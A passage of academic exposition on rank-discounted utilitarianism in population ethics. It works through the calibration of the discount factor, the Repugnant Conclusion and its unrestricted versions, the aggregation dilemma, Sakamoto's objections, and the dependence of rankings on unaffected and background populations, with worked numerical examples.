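Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, use a judgement about Mere Addition to narrow down the value of β. They imagine a history with 120 billion past people at level 1, a billion at 2, and a trillion future people at 10, where 2 is the level of a happy professor in a rich country today. They argue that adding one more life like the professor's surely wouldn't make this history worse.

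The people below the newcomer don't affect whether the addition is acceptable. Measured in units of the weight at the rank just below the newcomer's, the newcomer adds 2β, and moving the trillion people up a rank subtracts 10β(1 − β^(10¹²)). The addition is therefore acceptable only if β^(10¹²) is at least 0.8, which means β must be at least 0.999999999999777. At that minimum β, ten billion excellent lives rank below 1.13 trillion lives at 1% of their level. The corresponding number is a trillion under total utilitarianism and 1.30 trillion under number-dampened utilitarianism calibrated in the same way.

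The argument requires only that the professor's life would still be acceptable if the future were large or prosperous, not that it will be. A defender of rank discounting, who already rejects Mere Addition, could reject that judgement too, but it is much harder to deny that a happy professor's life is acceptable than to deny this of a life barely worth living.

Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could also reply by putting an upper bound on u. Suppose a life at 2 has utility 2 but a life at 10 has only 2.1. Then β can be as low as about 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹², which is low enough for ten billion people at 10 to outrank any number of people with 1% of their utility. This reply is compatible with Proposition 1, which already requires u to be bounded. But it gives almost no value to enormous gains for people who are already well off.

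### How many people should share a fixed stock?

Asheim and Zuber also apply the rule to a model from the economist Partha Dasgupta, in which a planner chooses the number of people, n, and divides a fixed amount of consumption, m, equally among them. Each person's well-being, x, is their consumption minus s, the amount needed for a neutral life. Utility is u(x) = (x + s)^(1−η)/(1 − η), which is more curved when η is higher.

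With m = 100, s = 1, η = 2 and c = 0, each person's utility above the neutral level is 1 − n/100. Critical-level utilitarianism maximises n(1 − n/100), so the best population is 50 people, each at well-being 1. Rank discounting replaces n with the sum of the weights, and so maximises (1 − βⁿ)(1 − n/100). The best population is then 44 people at well-being 1.27 if β = 0.99, and 21 people at 3.76 if β = 0.9. Under average utilitarianism and leximin, the best population is one person at 99.

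Asheim and Zuber prove that the optimal population in this model is always smaller under rank discounting than under critical-level utilitarianism, and take this to illustrate how rank discounting avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. They point out that as η grows, well-being under critical-level utilitarianism falls towards c. But with m fixed, it also falls towards c under rank discounting, so the model shows a difference in degree. At η = 10 and β = 0.9, the optimum is 52 people with well-being of 0.92 under rank discounting, compared with 77 people at 0.30 under critical-level utilitarianism. As η rises further, both approach 100 people at zero.

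Dasgupta calls choices like this one, where nobody exists yet, "Genesis problems". He considers them the wrong problem because real decisions add people to an existing population.

### Whether escape is possible or needed

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, use that point against the standard definition of the Repugnant Conclusion. That definition compares two populations that have nobody in common, whereas every real choice leaves at least the dead unaffected. They argue that if it is repugnant to create a huge number of barely good lives instead of a few excellent ones, it is just as repugnant when other people exist either way.

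Average utilitarianism then loses its apparent advantage. Suppose ten people are at −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. Adding the excellent lives gives an average of −0.5, and adding the barely good ones gives about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours the barely good lives, while total utilitarianism favours the excellent ones.

Their "unrestricted" Repugnant Conclusion is close to the denial of Strong Quality Addition:

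- Strong Quality Addition: there are levels y > z > 0 and a number k such that (x, (y)ₖ) ≻ (x, (z)ₙ) for every x and every n > k.
- Unrestricted Repugnant Conclusion: for every y > 0, every k and every z > 0, there are an n and an x, possibly empty, such that (x, (z)ₙ) ≻ (x, (y)ₖ).

Strong Quality Addition considers only larger groups at the lower level, while the unrestricted conclusion also allows smaller ones. Rank-discounted utilitarianism avoids the unrestricted conclusion too, because adding one person at 10 is better than adding any number of people at 1, whoever else exists. The earlier example of seven people at 2 isn't enough to show this, because adding a smaller group at 1 can be better. If one person is at 100, for example, adding one person at 1 (value 81.9) is better than adding seven people at 2 (value 52.4), because it moves the best-off person up fewer ranks.

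Spears and Budolfson agree that their main theorem does not cover rank-discounted utilitarianism. The theorem covers rules that satisfy Aggregation, under which any fixed group matters less and less as the rest of the population grows. Rank discounting with β = 0.9 violates Aggregation because a population with one person at −10 and everybody else at 10 is worse than an equally large one with everybody at 8, however many people there are.

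To include such rules, Spears and Budolfson extend the conclusion again so that the tiny benefits can go to existing people. Suppose a hundred people are at −20, and we can either add ten people at 10, or add ten people at −10 and raise each of the hundred by 0.1. Rank discounting favours the second option, which scores −179.10, over the first, which scores −179.99. Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible ranking has some implication of this kind, and conclude that repugnance can't be a reason to prefer one ranking to another.

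That conclusion depends on treating all these cases as equally repugnant. The last example depends on giving priority to the worst off, and somebody could object to it but not to the Repugnant Conclusion, or the reverse. Sakamoto doubts that even the unrestricted version is as counterintuitive as the original. Still, a person who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion because tiny benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few has reason to dislike the extended version too.

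Twenty-nine researchers, including Asheim, Zuber, Pivato, Spears, Stefánsson and Budolfson, signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021). They disagree about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, but they agree that avoiding it shouldn't be the central goal of population ethics, and that implying it isn't enough to rule out a theory. On that view, avoiding the conclusion is at most one point in the rule's favour, to weigh against the cases where the rule makes good lives count as a loss.

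## Weight on the worst off and dependence on unaffected people

The weights that cap the value of a large population also determine trade-offs between people who exist either way. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful shocks. To free him now, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him now however many people are watching. Total utilitarianism implies that we should wait if the audience is large enough, because small losses of enjoyment add up without limit.

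Leximin sides with Jones, but it would also let everybody else lose almost everything to spare the worst-off person a pinprick. In 2010 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden called these two problems the "tyranny of aggregation" and the "tyranny of non-aggregation". They asked whether a rule can escape both, and stated two weak requirements:

- Minimal aggregation: for at least one population size, if everybody except one person gains enough, a small enough loss to that person doesn't make things worse overall.
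- Minimal non-aggregation: if the worst-off person is badly off and gains enough, a small enough loss to each of the best off doesn't make things worse overall, however many of them there are.

Rank discounting can satisfy both, for the same reason that it takes a middle position on sacrifices for later generations. At β = 0.9, raising the worst-off person from 1 to 2 outweighs a drop from 10 to 9.9 for everybody else, however many there are. Under total utilitarianism, the drop outweighs the gain once there are eleven other people.

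### Giving up replication invariance

Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that, under standard conditions, no rule satisfies both requirements together with replication invariance. Replication invariance requires that the ranking of two equal-sized populations stay the same when we copy both the same number of times.

In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022), Asheim and Zuber show how the conflict arises for rules that weight people by rank. Replication invariance makes weights depend on relative position, such as being in the poorer half. Suppose the poorer half has 75% of the total weight, shared equally, and the richer half has 25%. In a population of 2,000, each poor person has a weight of 0.00075, while the thousand rich people together have 0.25. A gain of 1 to one poor person counts for less than a loss of 0.01 to each rich person. With more people, an even smaller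 loss to each rich person would outweigh the same gain.

Reserving a fixed share of the weight for the single worst-off person doesn't solve this. If two people are equally worst off and we help one of them, the reserved share goes to the other. The rule has to give the worst-off person all the weight, and then it fails minimal aggregation.

Asheim and Zuber therefore give up replication invariance, which they find less appealing when population size can vary. Their rule violates it. For example, at β = 0.9, a population with one person at 1 and one at 10 (value 9) is better than one with two people at 4 (value 6.84). If we make seven copies of each population, the order reverses, because the seven people at 1 push the seven at 10 into higher ranks, where their wellbeing gets less weight.

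The chapter also works out how fast the weights must shrink. Write a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for the weights at each rank, which never increase. Both requirements hold exactly when a₂ is positive and there is some κ > 0 such that, for every k,

a_k ≥ κ · (a_(k+1) + a_(k+2) + …).

In other words, nobody's weight may be negligible compared with the combined weight of everyone above them. Geometric weights satisfy this condition with κ = (1 − β)/β, which is 1/9 at β = 0.9. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail it, although their sum is finite. The person at rank 1,000 has only about a thousandth of the combined weight of the people above. A finite sum is enough to avoid the Repugnant, Very Sadistic and Reverse Repugnant Conclusions, but the aggregation dilemma requires the sum to converge faster.

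Geometric weights are one case of a wider class. Asheim and Zuber mention weights that fall in equal steps to zero, such as 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 at rank 10. These also meet both requirements, but they give no weight to anyone from rank 11 upwards. Throughout the class, the condition on κ implies that each step up the ranking leaves at most 1/(1 + κ) of the weight that remained before it, so the combined weight of everyone above rank k shrinks at least geometrically as k rises.

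### Sakamoto's objection

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, accepts that replication invariance must be given up. He proves that leximin is the only rule for comparing populations of the same size that satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle, replication invariance and a stronger non-aggregation principle. But he thinks minimal aggregation is too weak, since a rule can satisfy it even if it ignores the majority at every population size but one.

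One way to strengthen it is to require that large enough gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss, whatever the population size. Sakamoto calls this quantitative aggregation and proves that it conflicts with minimal non-aggregation, even without replication invariance. Suppose a gain of 1 to a worst-off person outweighs a loss of 0.1 to each of the best off, and gains of 1 to ten people outweigh one person's loss of 0.5. Start with 11 badly-off people and 330 well-off people:

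1. Help the 11 one at a time. Each of them gains 1, and each of the 330 loses 1.1 in total.
2. Now take 0.5 from each of the 11 three times, each time giving 1 to a different ten of the well off.

The badly off end up 0.5 below where they started and the well off 0.1 below, so everybody is worse off, although no step was supposed to make things worse. Every view that escapes the dilemma violates this principle, so the fact that rank discounting violates it is hardly an objection to rank discounting.

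Sakamoto's second version, ratio aggregation, is harder to dismiss. It requires that large enough gains to some fixed *share* of the population, such as 90%, outweigh one person's small loss. Ratio aggregation is compatible with minimal non-aggregation, but rank discounting violates ratio aggregation for every β below 1, because the best-off 90% have almost no weight in a large enough population. With a thousand people and β = 0.9, a gain of 1 to each of the best-off 900 counts for less than a loss of 0.0003 to the worst-off person.

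Sakamoto's own example divides the weight by ρ = 1.01 at each rank, so β is about 0.99, and uses the square root of well-being as utility. It compares these two populations:

- a million people at 100;
- one person at 90, 999 people at 100 and 999,000 people at 300.

With weights starting at 1, moving from the first population to the second lowers the worst-off person's weighted utility by √100 − √90, or about 0.51. Each of the 999,000 gains about 7.32 in utility, but their weights add up to only 0.0048, so their total weighted gain is about 0.035. The rule therefore ranks the first population higher. The ranking would reverse only if the 999,000 were above about 13,570 instead of at 300.

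A higher β helps with this example but not with the general problem, because for any β below 1, enough people at 100 between the person at 90 and the people at 300 would leave those at 300 with just as little weight. At β = 1 − 10⁻¹², this would take about 30 trillion people at 100.

With the same ρ and utility function, a thousand people at 100 also outrank a million at 99. Sakamoto compares this to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, but it is milder, because larger numbers can still make up for a small enough gap in well-being. Two people at 99 outrank one at 100, and a million at 99.995 outrank a thousand at 100. Still, many people would think a million lives at 99 are clearly better than a thousand at 100.

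Sakamoto proposes a different rule for populations of the same size. It adds up how far people fall below a poverty threshold θ and combines the result with average well-being:

λ · Σ (x_i − θ), summed over everyone below θ, + (1 − λ) · (average well-being).

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, can vary with population size. At λ = 0.2, a gain of 1 to someone who remains below the threshold adds at least 0.2. A loss of 0.2 to everyone else subtracts at most 0.16, because losses are averaged rather than summed. A gain of 1 each to 90% of the population adds 0.72, whatever the population size.

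Sakamoto admits a serious flaw and illustrates it with a nation called Omelas, the name of Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 0, the rule approves of lowering one person from 0 to −100 if everybody else rises from 100 to 200. The loss counts for 20 and the gains for almost 80. He suggests replacing well-being in the average with a bounded function of it, but then large gains to the well off count for almost nothing. Rank discounting has the same problem. At β = 0.9, with utility equal to well-being, the victim's loss counts for 90 and the gains to a large population for about 810.

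### How bystanders change a decision

Suppose only two people exist, A at well-being 20 and B at 50. A policy would cost A 10 and give B 11.2. At β = 0.9, B has 0.9 of A's weight, so the policy is a slight improvement: B's gain counts for 9.07 and A's loss for 9. Now add a third person, at 30, whom the policy doesn't affect. B moves to rank 3, and the policy makes things worse because B's gain now counts for only 8.16, while A's loss still counts for 9.

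With 100 unaffected people between A and B, B's weight falls to about 0.00002 of A's. B would have to gain about 418,000 to make up for A's loss of 10. The people in between have nothing at stake, and their presence makes neither A nor B better or worse off.

Rank discounting therefore violates Arrhenius's non-extreme priority condition, which Asheim and Zuber concede is a drawback. The condition requires that, for some number of people, a slight gain to one person does not outweigh a very large loss to all of them. With 131 unaffected people ranked between the person who gains and the better-off people who lose, a gain of 0.01 outweighs a loss of 1,000 to each person who loses, however many there are. The violation is compatible with minimal aggregation, which only has to hold for one population size.

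Choosing other weights wouldn't solve this problem. Asheim and Zuber show that no rule that adds up utilities above a fixed critical level, using fixed nonincreasing weights for each rank, can satisfy Arrhenius's condition and also avoid the Repugnant, Very Sadistic and Reverse Repugnant Conclusions. To avoid the Repugnant and Very Sadistic Conclusions, the weights must have a finite sum, and then adding enough unaffected people can make the weight of everybody above them as small as we like.

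Pivato gives a more vivid case. Ten billion people live at 100 and fifty live at 99, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. We can either evacuate some people to a lunar colony, which will grow into a civilisation of a trillion people at 1,000,000, or use the resources to raise the fifty from 99 to 100, perhaps through minor cosmetic surgery. If the weights shrink fast enough, the rule favours helping the fifty. With geometric weights, this happens when β is no higher than about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁹. The professor example in the previous section requires a β much closer to 1, so someone who accepts that calibration can choose the colony here, but they would face the same problem if the ten billion were replaced by a much larger population.

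### Counting the dead and the far future

Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies existence independence, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the existence of people who have the same well-being in both. Evaluators can therefore ignore these unaffected people when comparing the options. Under rank discounting, they can safely do so only in special cases, such as when the unaffected people are worse off than everyone else.

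Asheim and Zuber accept that evaluators have to predict population policy in the far future, because later choices about having children affect how good it is to add people today. Suppose we can add a person at wellbeing level 5, and everybody else who matters to the comparison will live later, at level 10. With six such people, the neutral level is 4.69, so adding the person is an improvement. With seven, it is 5.22, so the addition makes things worse.

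Evaluators also have to count the dead to keep their judgements consistent over time. In the example of A and B, the policy is bad while the person at 30 is alive. If evaluators stop counting that person after death, the policy becomes good, although nothing has changed for A or B. Critics of this kind of dependence ask why the quality of Euclid's life should affect a decision today.

Pivato considers several ways to limit the damage:

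- Count only the people whom our decisions affect. But we can't always predict who they are. If two isolated colonies later made contact, their combined ranking could reverse a preference that each held separately.
- Ignore the past. This has the inconsistency just described.
- Count only people whose well-being we can estimate. Then an archaeological discovery about the Achaemenid Empire could change which policy is best today.
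- Ignore everyone who lived before some fixed date. The date would be arbitrary, and the far future would remain unknown.
- Assign probabilities to the unknown lives and maximise expected value.

Pivato favours the last option and suggests relying less on rank and more on a concave utility function, so that errors about rank matter less. For rank discounting, this means setting β very close to 1.

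He also worries about prehistoric people, whose numbers and well-being we hardly know. Geometric weights make this less of a problem than he suggests. By independence of the worst off, prehistoric lives don't affect the ranking if they were worse than every other life in the comparison. Unaffected people can change a decision only if they are better off than some of the people it affects and worse off than others or, when the decision changes how many people exist, if they are better off than all of them.

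### Very large background populations

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study what happens when the unaffected population is enormous. They keep the proportions at each level of well-being fixed and let the numbers grow. How a rank-discounted rule then behaves depends on its weights:

- If the weights fall towards a positive floor, and eventually follow a convex curve, the rule converges to total utilitarianism, as long as nobody in the options is worse off than the worst-off background person. Each added life ends up with roughly the floor weight.
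- If the weights are geometric, the rule converges to critical-level leximin (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's version, which first makes the sizes match), as long as the background includes levels below, above and between all the levels at stake. The critical level is that of the *best-off* background person.

A positive floor on the weights makes comparisons depend less on unaffected people, but it also makes the sum of the weights infinite, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion when c = 0.

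The background population doesn't have to be very large at β = 0.9. Suppose one option adds two people at 99, and another adds one at 98 and one at 1,000. With no background population, the second option is far better. If 86 people at 100 already exist, the first is better, because the difference of 1 between the worse-off added people outweighs the difference of 901 between the better-off ones.

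Tarsney and Thomas derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, that in some cases adding one person just below the best-off level makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives can make up for it. For example, if 72 people are at 10, adding one person at 9.9 together with any number at 20 is worse than adding nobody. "This seems crazy to us", they write. They could understand the result if it came from someone who thought all new lives were bad, or who objected to lower averages or more inequality, but neither view explains it here.

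The practical effect of this dependence turns on who is in the background population. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If those animals' lives were worse than every human life at stake, they do not affect the comparison under geometric weights. The roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived also make little difference if β is at the minimum from the professor example. Even if all of them ranked between the people affected, they would reduce the weight of those above them by only about 2%.

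Well-off people in the future are a bigger problem. If humanity kept its present numbers until the Earth became uninhabitable, another 10¹⁷ people would live. At the same β, if a newcomer ranked below that many better-off people, the newcomer's neutral level would be almost as high as those people's wellbeing. Distant civilisations could have the same effect, and Tarsney and Thomas note that at least 99% of the universe lies beyond our reach.

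One proposal is to ignore everyone outside our causal future, that is, everyone our actions can't reach. Tarsney and Thomas give three replies, the first of which is that this abandons the idea that we have reason to make the *world* better. It is hard to see why an act that makes the world worse should count as good because it improves the part our actions can reach.

Second, planners who share the same values and information can work against each other. The original example uses average utilitarianism, but the problem also arises for rank discounting. In the case of A and B, an earlier planner might decide whether the third person lives early, with wellbeing 31, or late, with wellbeing 30. If that person lives early, a later planner will ignore them and adopt the policy, giving a total value of 78.72. If they live late, the later planner will count them and reject the policy, giving 78.75.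 The earlier planner therefore chooses the worse life solely to influence the later decision, although an early life without the policy would give a higher total of 79.56.

Third, the proposal still counts many background lives. Our choices may change which wild animals are born over the next century, but they probably have little effect on how many live at each level of well-being. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of mammals alone at about 10¹². The proposal has a further weakness for rank discounting, because the well-off future people who pose the greatest problem are inside our causal future and would still count.
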